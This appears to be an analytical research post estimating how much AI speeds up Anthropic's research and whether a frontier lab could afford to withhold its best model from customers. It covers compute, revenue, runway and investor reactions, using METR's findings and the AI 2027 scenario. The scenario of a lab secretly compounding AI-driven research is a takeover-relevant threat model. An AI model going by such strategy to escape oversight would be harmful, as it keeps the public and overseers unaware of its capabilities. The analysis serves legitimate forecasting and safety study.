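METR's staff then spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 working with Anthropic's internal data. They saw data on training runs and compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for future ones, and they interviewed employees. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR used to measure progress, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

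METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the extra speed to AI but considers that share very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant and that fully autonomous work still contributes little.

METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because it includes the scores of three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had not changed. If A were in Anthropic's position, B would therefore underestimate A's speed, and A could make the same mistake about B.

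The measured speedup also depends on which index is used. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, while outside estimates using Epoch's version put it on the existing trend. His best guess was that Anthropic's index includes more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics. Todd thinks programming matters more for speeding up AI research. Customers who use models for other work may have seen less improvement.

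METR warns that its estimate may be too high. The acceleration might apply only to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, not to messier work. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, or that Anthropic may have understated it. Some METR staff disagreed with parts of the analysis. The estimate might also prove too low if AI takes over more research tasks.

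Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap" to other developers. Anthropic disclosed roughly how fast it was going but not its methods, which protects its advantage whether or not it sells the models.

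Anthropic also had an interest in reporting fast progress, which makes a lab look more valuable, because it was weeks away from selling shares to the public. METR had less reason to exaggerate because it takes no payment for its work, although labs give it access to their models. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

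Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration." METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old speed and that 80% of the increase comes from AI, so AI alone would raise the speed to about 1.7 times the old one. That falls slightly short if the threshold requires AI alone to double the pace of progress, but the uncertainty in both estimates is far larger than the gap between 1.7 and 2. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

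### The current research multiplier

METR measured how quickly models improve, which corresponds to total speed in the earlier calculations. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the research multiplier, which depends on the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms. The middle row of the table uses METR's benchmark estimate, and the other two use the ends of its wider range. All three rows assume that 80% of the extra speed comes from AI.

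| Anthropic's measured acceleration | Total speed due to AI | Multiplier if algorithms are 30% of progress | Multiplier if they are 50% | Multiplier if they are 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

Assuming an even split between algorithms and compute, the multiplier is about 2.4 and could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4. This figure should probably be lowered somewhat, because AI helps most with the easily graded kind of task that the index measures. The best-supported estimate of Anthropic's research multiplier in October 2026 is therefore about 2, within a range of 1.5 to 4.

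The evidence that AI noticeably speeds up Anthropic's research is fairly firm. Anthropic's own estimates and METR's investigation both support it, and METR specifically checked whether training compute offered another explanation. The size of the speedup is much less certain. The estimate relies on one company, one index and about a year of data, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic are very unsure how to fit the evidence together, according to the German translation of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

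A multiplier of 2 would be slightly above the 1.9 that AI 2027 imagined for the end of 2026, so Anthropic has probably made up the shortfall that the scenario's authors found early in the year. It is harder to judge whether the speedup will last. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in that conclusion.

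A multiplier of 2 gives A a total speed of 1.5. If A starts ahead by three months of progress at ordinary speed and B's multiplier stays at 1.5, then half a year later A can hold back each model for three months and still match B. If B's multiplier is also 2, A can wait only two months, or 20 days if its starting lead was one month. METR's investigation covered only Anthropic, and OpenAI has published no comparable figure, so a lab in A's position cannot tell which of these cases applies.

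The multiplier is also too small to make giving up customers cheap. If A stopped serving customers entirely and moved that compute to research, it would gain about two ordinary months of progress in a year. At Anthropic's reported third-quarter sales, each month gained would cost about $31 billion in revenue.

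## Whether a lab can pay for its compute without selling its best model

With a research multiplier of about 2, a lab gains little research by giving up sales, so it can choose not to match a rival's release only if it can afford to lose those sales. Whether it can pay for its compute without them depends on how much compute it owns or has under contract, how it finances that compute, and how much of the bill its current sales cover.

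### How much compute each lab has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the best public estimates of the compute that five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The estimates are in units of the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Lab | Compute, December 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Who owns most of the chips |
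|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX, its parent |

OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that capacity into a number of chips, using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. It checks the result against OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, which implies 1.64 million chips.

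The Anthropic estimate is less certain because it starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that much of Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, or that its Amazon and Google chips were cheaper. Anthropic had the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s at one Amazon campus in Indiana, so a total above one million H100 equivalents is plausible.

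For Google and Meta, it is hard to tell how much of the parent company's compute reaches the AI lab. Google owned roughly five million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with uses such as recommendation systems.

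These figures are almost a year old. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so the ranking may already have changed.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on paying customers in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Dean's forecast of 28% for a leading lab in 2026 fits Anthropic well but not OpenAI. If OpenAI still uses half its compute for customers, it could double its research compute by no longer serving them, while Anthropic could increase its own by about half.

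A lab may be unable to switch some of that serving compute to research, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft use it to run the labs' models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total compute in 2025. If that share has held, more than a third of the compute that serves Anthropic's customers would be unavailable to its researchers.

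### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and owe

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added its third-quarter results on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the quarter, a run rate of about $68 billion a year. Compute and infrastructure cost about $10 billion that quarter, according to *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). The company's 2026 figures are unaudited.

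OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 results public, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion and its total costs as $34 billion, and treats the numbers as reported, not filed.

| Lab and period | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute bill ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
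|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | 16.3 | $0.80 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6 | 7.3 | $0.63 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.3 | 8.95 | $1.82 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | About 10 | $1.70 |
| Anthropic, year from October 2026, if sales stay flat | 67.8 | 69.8 in commitments due | $0.97 |

In 2025 neither company's sales covered the cost of its compute. Anthropic's now do, but its bill is about to grow. It owes $69.8 billion within 12 months on contracts it has already signed, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is slightly more than a year of sales at the third-quarter rate. By Tom's Hardware's estimates, partner fees and marketing take about 19 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's revenue, which would leave $55 billion, enough for about four fifths of the payments due, before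 staff costs.

Later bills are larger. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts the company's long-term commitments at $900.9 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030. After the first year's payments, about $380 billion of that half remains to be paid over 39 months, or $117 billion a year. Anthropic's sales would have to grow by about 70% from their third-quarter level to match that. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

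Anthropic also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised about $105 billion more. That money would cover its commitments until early 2029 if it had no revenue and no other expenses. A lab in this position easily passes the self-sufficiency test for the next year or two, but after that it needs growing sales or new investors.

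Anthropic could also cut its compute costs. SpaceXAI rents it Nvidia chips for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic can end the deal on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in January and March 2027. But SpaceXAI can end it too, so part of Anthropic's research capacity depends on a competitor's willingness to keep renting it chips.

OpenAI's position is harder to judge. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, Epoch AI reports. Its annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, so its revenue would have to average two and a half times that rate over 2026 to cover compute alone. OpenAI may have managed this, but the listing papers it filed in June are confidential and it may not go public until 2027, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale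 de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026).

The two revenue run rates would be hard to compare even with both sets of accounts. When a cloud partner sells Claude, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue and the partner's cut as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only its 20% share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models. In a memo reported in Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown*, OpenAI's chief revenue officer alleged that Anthropic had overstated its run rate by billions. The accounting difference may explain part of the dispute.

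### Labs with other sources of money

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so neither needs sales of its best model to buy chips. Google is better placed than Meta to leave a competitor's release unanswered, because it would recover some of the lost sale if a company dropped Gemini for Claude. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, and Google owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the price of the share sale. Google also resells Claude (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026).

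DeepMind still has to compete for chips inside Google. The cloud business cannot rent out the chips DeepMind uses, perhaps to Anthropic at a good price. Epoch AI notes that spending on data centres and chips already takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. If DeepMind stopped bringing in customers, it would have to justify its share of the chips to Google's management instead of to outside investors. Managers may be easier to convince because they can see its unreleased models.

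Meta has less to lose by withholding a model because it has no cloud business to sell one through. But it does not own all the compute it needs. In late 2025 it signed large deals to rent compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and many of its own chips run the systems that choose posts and ads.

SpaceXAI can earn money by renting out compute, which doesn't require selling a model. At the end of 2025 it had about 615,000 H100 equivalents. It has since agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which holds about 300,000, and part of Colossus 2. It also rents capacity to Google. At $3.1 billion a month, the Anthropic contract alone would bring in about $37 billion a year, more than twice OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025, so the revenue lost by skipping a model release would matter little to SpaceXAI.

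A lab that withholds its models most wants compute for its own research, and SpaceXAI is giving some of its compute to a rival. A lab that expected its research to compound soon would be unlikely to do this. SpaceXAI is also expanding Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, so it may expect to have enough for both its rival and its own research. Either way, owning chips lets a lab withhold its models but gives it no particular reason to do so.

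Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres and has leased about $161 billion worth of Google-designed chips from Broadcom for five years. These leases give Anthropic more control over its hardware, but they also make it more dependent on sales because it can't end them early.

### What older models would keep earning

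How much a lab loses by skipping a release depends on how many customers would settle for its older models. Azhar found that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. If the share from models older than a given age shrinks by the same percentage with each added month, about 55% comes from models no more than three months old. So if Anthropic had released nothing for the past three months, customers who now bring in more than half of its sales would have had to choose between an older Claude and a competitor.

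Few of Anthropic's customers have promised to stay. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and in June customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn. Even if all of that fell due within a year, it would be only 16% of Anthropic's current annualized revenue.

Most customers would probably stay for a while without a contract. Nobody has published a half-life for revenue, and the nearest substitute is the six to 12 months that PitchBook gives for benchmark leads. Using it should overstate the loss if switching costs last longer, as PitchBook argues. With sales otherwise flat, older models would then keep earning these shares of the lab's previous revenue:

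| Time without a new model | Sales halve every 6 months | Sales halve every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 71% | 84% |
| 6 months | 50% | 71% |
| 12 months | 25% | 50% |

After three months the lab would have lost 16% to 29% of its sales. That would mean roughly 30% to 50% of the customers who would have used a newer model had left.

Another check is Anthropic's weak third quarter, when sales were 40% below the $28 billion they would have reached at the second quarter's growth rate of 144%. Growth was bound to slow as the company got bigger, so weaker models explain at most that 40% shortfall, but a deliberate pause could reduce sales by more.

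Lost growth among customers who stay could matter more than the customers who leave. Anthropic's existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). If customers kept using an old model but stopped finding new work for it, the table above would not show a loss, but Anthropic would miss most of the spending growth it is counting on to pay for chips.

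Losing some of this revenue would be no great sacrifice. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint thinks these probably include AI labs that train their models on Claude's answers. Those labs would have little use for an old model. If Anthropic withheld its newest one, it would lose their money but also stop helping them catch up.

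### Applying the break-even rule to Anthropic

Under the earlier break-even rule, withholding a model increases research compute only while the share of compute it frees exceeds p times q. Here p is the share of future compute that the lab must pay for from revenue, and q is the share of revenue it loses by withholding the model.

Anthropic has about $450 billion of commitments due by the end of 2030. Its cash at the end of September would cover 29% of that, or 53% with the money from its share sale, so the share left uncovered, p, is between 47% and 71%. The true share is probably higher, because Anthropic will spend some of the cash on staff, and thezvi expects it to need more compute than it has ordered. New investment would lower p.

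Suppose, as in the earlier example, that keeping its best model inside frees a quarter of Anthropic's serving compute, or about 7% of its total. Anthropic then breaks even if it loses 10% to 14% of its revenue. Over six months without a new model, the half-lives above imply an average loss of 16% to 28%. Withholding would therefore leave Anthropic with less research compute in the long run, by a margin that ranges from narrow to wide depending on the assumptions. If Anthropic could not move the capacity on its partners' clouds to research, it would break even only at a smaller revenue loss.

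The gain before then would also be small. Training, research and internal use take about two thirds of Anthropic's compute, so the extra 7% would raise research compute by a tenth. With the square-root returns assumed earlier, algorithmic progress would be about 5% faster. At a multiplier of 2, withholding the model for six months would add about 18 days of algorithmic progress, measured at the pace without AI help, and lose $5 billion to $9.5 billion in sales. At a multiplier of 10, the same six months would add about three months. Algorithms supply only about half of normal progress, so the lab's total progress would gain about nine days in the first case and a month and a half in the second.

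The figures could be better for OpenAI. If serving customers still takes half its compute, the same policy would free 12.5% of the total, and OpenAI would break even at a revenue loss of 12.5% or more, depending on how much of its compute investors paid for. Many of its roughly one billion users probably follow benchmark results less closely than the software companies that buy Claude. But OpenAI has published too little about its 2026 finances for outsiders to work out p.

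### When customers and researchers want the same chips

The calculation so far assumes that compute sits idle when a lab withholds its best model, but it won't if other customers are waiting for that compute. Anthropic was short of compute in the spring of 2026, when Claude's users faced tighter limits and periodic outages, according to Axios. Some also found that Claude Code had disappeared from the $20-a-month plan, in what Anthropic called a limited test. OpenAI used the complaints to court developers who used Claude.

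Over the first half of that year, Anthropic earned almost $7 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers, yet it kept about two thirds of its compute for training, research and its own staff. It was turning away business. This may have been partly for practical reasons, since a lab cannot easily divert chips in the middle of a training run, and the shortage may have been confined to busy hours. But if Anthropic could have moved the chips and chose not to, it valued another dollar of research compute at several dollars of sales. That is some evidence that a lab will give up revenue for research, though Anthropic was still selling its models and limiting only how much people used them.

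By the summer it was paying for more of both. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half its compute bill, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. Rijo quotes the company as blaming its operating loss "primarily" on the short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.70.

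A shortage gives a lab some protection against losing customers. Suppose it could sell 20% more than it has the capacity to serve. If a sixth of the demand went to a rival with a better model, the remaining demand would still fill the lab's capacity, and revenue would not fall. But its chips would be as busy as before, so its researchers would get no extra compute.

To move compute to research, the lab would have to deliberately tighten its usage limits. If it turned away a quarter of its usage, it would free a quarter of its serving compute and lose about a quarter of its sales. Both amounts grow in proportion to the usage it refuses, so it would gain more compute than it lost only if revenue pays for a smaller share of its future compute than customers use today. Anthropic's revenue would pay for 47% to 71% of its future compute, while customers use 27% of its compute today, so it would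 lose compute overall however little usage it refused.

A lab that gave up compute might also struggle to buy it back. By May 2026, the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. That month, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had held 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from a 20% share and their compute grows a third faster than the world's total, they will be using about 80% within five years. Long before then, a rival could take the lab's place in the queue for new chips.

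## How long investors will wait

A lab that withholds its best model has to live on its cash and its investors' patience while sales weaken. Runway is how long the cash lasts at the current rate of loss. Withholding a model adds the lost sales to that loss, so

runway = cash / (monthly loss + monthly revenue given up)

### Anthropic's runway

Anthropic held $131.8 billion at the end of September 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq in November. Anthropic (2026) reports receiving $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven chip and cloud companies. The total raised is about $12 billion more than first reported because the underwriters used their option to buy extra shares. Together with the September balance, this gives Anthropic about $249 billion before fees.

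Anthropic's cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, at $3.9 billion, although Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same period. Most of that loss came from convertible notes, which cost Anthropic more on paper as the company became more valuable, according to thezvi. The net loss is therefore the wrong figure to put in the formula, which would then show the money lasting a year and a half.

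A better estimate uses Anthropic's future payments. Its contracts require about $5.8 billion a month until September 2027, then an average of about $9.8 billion a month until the end of 2030. Its cash costs other than compute were roughly $1.8 billion a month in the third quarter. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* puts Anthropic's revenue run rate at the end of October at $81 billion a year, or $6.75 billion a month. If sales stayed there, Anthropic would lose about $0.9 billion a month until September 2027 and $4.8 billion a month after that.

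Suppose Anthropic withheld its best model and lost half its sales, or $3.4 billion a month. At the first-year loss, the formula gives 249 / (0.9 + 3.4), or 58 months. Larger bills after the first year cut that to 36 months. The table shows the same two-stage calculation for other cases. The 16% and 28% are the average losses over six months implied by the earlier half-lives.

| Share of sales given up | Revenue given up per month | Runway |
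|---|---|---|
| 16% | $1.1 billion | 50 months |
| 28% | $1.9 billion | 44 months |
| 50% | $3.4 billion | 36 months |
| 100% | $6.75 billion | 26 months |

Anthropic would probably come under pressure before its cash ran out. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company warned investors that its sales vary with use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could strain its liquidity and raise the risk of default on its financing agreements. Rising sales of its older models would give it more time.

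A leading lab has enough cash to delay a release for a few months. Under the earlier assumptions, a lab with a multiplier of 2 can hold back a model for two or three months and still match its rival. In AI 2027, six months pass between OpenBrain's decision to withhold Agent-2 and its next public release. Anthropic could pay its bills through either delay without any sales.

Cash matters much more to a lab that gives up its customers and lives on its savings until its research produces results. In the earlier calculation from Gan's equations, such a lab finished after about 15 months on the fast path and 47 months on the slow one, provided its compute kept growing for a year. With no sales, Anthropic's money would last 26 months, which is 11 months longer than the fast path takes but 21 months shorter than the slow one. Anthropic could not know in advance which path it was on. Both paths start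 with an AI that can automate software engineering, so a lab that gave up its customers before it had one would need its money to last longer.

### Labs that sell little or nothing

A lab without customers gives up no revenue by withholding a model, so its runway is its cash divided by its spending. The best-known example is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which plans only one product. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024. It raised $1 billion within four months, and investors later valued it at a reported $32 billion, according to Singh in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Nvidia invested another $5 billion in July 2026. Singh cites The Economist's total of $8 billion raised, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion.

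SSI seems to have kept to its plan for at least two years. In July 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) still described it as a lab with no product. Globes reported in late August that SSI could be about to unveil one, but Singh's later profile mentions no release.

Sutskever thinks the returns from scaling up today's models are diminishing and wants to find a different method, according to 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*. SSI shows that investors will fund years of research without sales, but not that they would do so because a lab's current models speed up its research, which is what A's investors would be betting on. SSI's backers also knew from the start not to expect sales, so a lack of them would not be a disappointment.

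Nvidia's investment in SSI suggests how a lab can prove its progress to investors without publishing it. Nvidia received rare access to SSI's secret research, and I infer that it found important progress there. But Nvidia will also supply SSI's chips. SSI had mostly used Google's chips, and SSI expects the switch to Nvidia's next generation to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. Some of Nvidia's investment may come back to it as chip sales, so it had a reason to invest even if it was unsure about the research.

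The amounts are also small next to a leading lab's costs. If SSI still had all $7 billion, it could spend about $190 million a month for three years. Anthropic's compute cost more than $3 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026.

Investors have funded many research start-ups on similar terms. The Economist, cited by Singh, counted 29 labs founded over two years that had raised a total of $23 billion. That sum would pay for about seven months of Anthropic's compute. Fewer than 35% of the labs had released a commercial product. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion and already offers Tinker, a service for customising AI models.

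Discovery Loop, a newer lab, is making a bet closer to A's. Jeff Dean, a veteran Google engineer, launched it with other Google researchers in August 2026 to automate scientific research. Google's cloud supplies its compute for now. An automated forecast by FutureSearch gives a median of 0.21 gigawatts for Discovery Loop's own compute capacity, about a seventh of what OpenAI said Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The forecast is weak evidence, but a lab with this kind of funding is unlikely to have enough compute to overtake the leaders unless its methods are much better than theirs.

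### Labs whose investors paid for growth

In 2025 a start-up founder told Field and colleagues that labs had to raise another $20 billion every year. Anthropic raised at least nine times that in 2026.

| Company | Date (2026) | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March | About $110 billion | About $850 billion |
| Anthropic | May | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI | June | $85.7 billion | About $1.77 trillion |
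| Anthropic | November | $117.6 billion | About $1.5 trillion |

Anthropic's November valuation of $1.5 trillion counts staff options and similar claims on shares. Without them it was about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal. At the higher figure, investors were paying more than 18 times annualized October sales, so most of the price depended on future growth.

Analysts disagreed on how much growth to expect. The Tech Portal reports early views ranging from a fair value of $92 a share at Morningstar to a two-year target of $155 at Melius Research. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day just above $97, 17% over the offer price, even as US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

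OpenAI has put off its listing. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing, calling it an "ill-advised moment" and citing the work needed on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Fears of an AI catastrophe had grown in the preceding days (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

Weak sales could be another reason for the delay. La Región's *La creadora de ChatGPT prevé salir a Bolsa en 2027* (2026) reports that documents sent to OpenAI's investors put annualised revenue at around $50 billion, some $20 billion less than expected. Axios had reported a figure near $70 billion weeks earlier. Outsiders cannot tell which figure is right, because OpenAI publishes no accounts.

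### What labs tell investors about unreleased models

Anthropic warns investors that safety could interfere with its releases. It makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that it will get them right, according to NDTV Profit. If AI begins to build its own successors, new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard, and flaws could pass from one model to the next, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic also told investors not to expect revenue to keep growing at similar rates.

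On the day Anthropic listed its shares, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and deployment of AI systems for as long as safety required. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). thezvi read the prospectus as less firm. In his view, Anthropic would not slow down on its own and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

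These statements prepare investors for a delay on safety grounds, but not for a lab that withholds a safe, finished model because its own researchers can make better use of it. Anthropic has told investors that it needs both frequent releases and AI that improves AI, but it has not published a rule for choosing between them when they conflict.

Labs may also become more eager to please customers as a listing approaches. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* compares two announcements from the same day in September. Anthropic, which was close to publishing its prospectus, released new versions of Fable and Mythos that refused fewer legitimate requests. OpenAI, which was further from listing, limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. The contrast fits the idea that a coming share sale pushes a lab to sell more, but Anthropic's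 customers had also been complaining for months.

### Whether investors would reward a hidden lead

Six months without a new model would cost Anthropic roughly $6 billion to $11 billion in sales at the October run rate. That is less than 1% of a $1.5 trillion valuation. Investors who believed the extra research would produce a much more valuable product sooner should hardly notice the loss.

One funding round gives this argument some support. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Seven weeks later it raised its $65 billion. The investors knew it had a strong model that the public could not use, and they still paid a record price. But Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter, and it had told the world what Mythos could do. The round is therefore weak evidence of how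 investors would treat a lab that hides its results while its sales fall.

Investors follow the quality of the models on sale. When reports of Anthropic's weaker third-quarter revenue appeared, prediction markets marked the company down by only about 4%, which thezvi attributes to traders already knowing that its models had compared poorly with rivals'. So A's investors could lower their valuation within days of B's release, well before any drop in sales showed up in A's accounts.

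A new release can also give investors evidence quickly. Anthropic's run rate at the end of September, $71 billion, was only about 5% above its third-quarter average. It rose another 14% in October, the first full month after Opus 5.5 went on sale. Opus 5.5 may not have caused all of that increase, but investors could see the higher revenue, and an unreleased model has no sales for them to see.

If A released nothing, investors could not tell from that alone whether it had a remarkable secret model or its new model had failed. Suppose, as an illustration, that A would be worth 50% more if it had a large lead and 20% less if it had fallen behind. Without a release, investors should then value A more highly only if they thought the chance of a large lead was above 29%. A could use outside evidence, such as METR's study of Anthropic, or let partners try the model to persuade investors that a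 lead was more likely. But rivals would see some of the same evidence, so A would lose some of its secrecy.

Share prices do not yet provide a clean test of how investors react when a lab withholds a model to speed up its own research. OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, and Anthropic's began trading only on 19 November 2026. SpaceX, Google and Meta are listed, but their share prices also reflect their rocket, advertising and cloud computing businesses.

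### What a listing changes

A listed US company must publish accounts every quarter and report certain major events within days. A private lab can explain a bad quarter to a few large investors, but a listed lab must do so publicly, where rivals and customers can see it. If Anthropic withheld a model for three months, the lost sales would show up in one or two quarterly reports.

US law does not generally require a company to announce a product it has finished but not released. It does forbid misleading investors, who can sue if a false statement costs them money. A lab would risk such a suit if it promised frequent releases while planning to keep its next model internal, or if it hinted at an internal lead it did not have. Legally, a lab's safest course is to say little about unreleased models, which leaves investors to judge it by its sales.

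Listing also makes it harder for a lab to reassure investors privately. Regulation FD, a US rule, bars a listed company from giving important information to selected shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential. SSI could let Nvidia study its research before the public knew anything about it. Anthropic could still do this with a partner under a confidentiality agreement, but not with the thousands of funds and individuals who now own its shares.

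Anthropic's shareholders cannot vote to force a release. The seven co-founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board, and the company must balance shareholders' interests against its stated public benefit. thezvi notes that the founders keep their 50.1% even if Anthropic issues more shares. Their control starts to lapse only if the group that holds the share includes fewer than three of them for 90 days in a row.

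The founders' control protects them from being removed, but it cannot stop the share price from falling. To raise another $100 billion, Anthropic would have to issue about 1.2 billion new shares at $83 each, or 2.4 billion at half that price. A lower share price would also make employees who hold shares poorer, and rivals could hire them more easily.

The Tech Portal reports that most existing holders cannot sell their shares for up to 180 days after the offering, and the co-founders and other large holders for up to a year. But about 3.6 billion shares, roughly a quarter of those outstanding at the offer price, can trade earlier, including up to 10% of what non-founder employees hold. Those shares are more than enough to move the price if A-style withholding alarmed the market.

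Lenders have less reason than shareholders to be patient, because bondholders would receive only their interest even if secret research succeeded, while shareholders could make large gains. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and thezvi puts the yield on its junior debt at around 8.5%.

### Other sources of patient money

Among outside investors, suppliers have the most reason to tolerate weak sales. The companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering include Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC, which all profit when AI labs buy chips. These suppliers gain from heavy research spending whether or not Anthropic releases the results, as long as it can pay.

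But Anthropic's prospectus, quoted by The Business Times, warns that some compute providers need outside financing to buy chips and build capacity. If that financing became scarce or expensive, Anthropic could receive less compute than it ordered, or receive it late. So if withholding a release made lenders doubt that A could pay its suppliers, A could lose some of its future chips without any shareholder selling.

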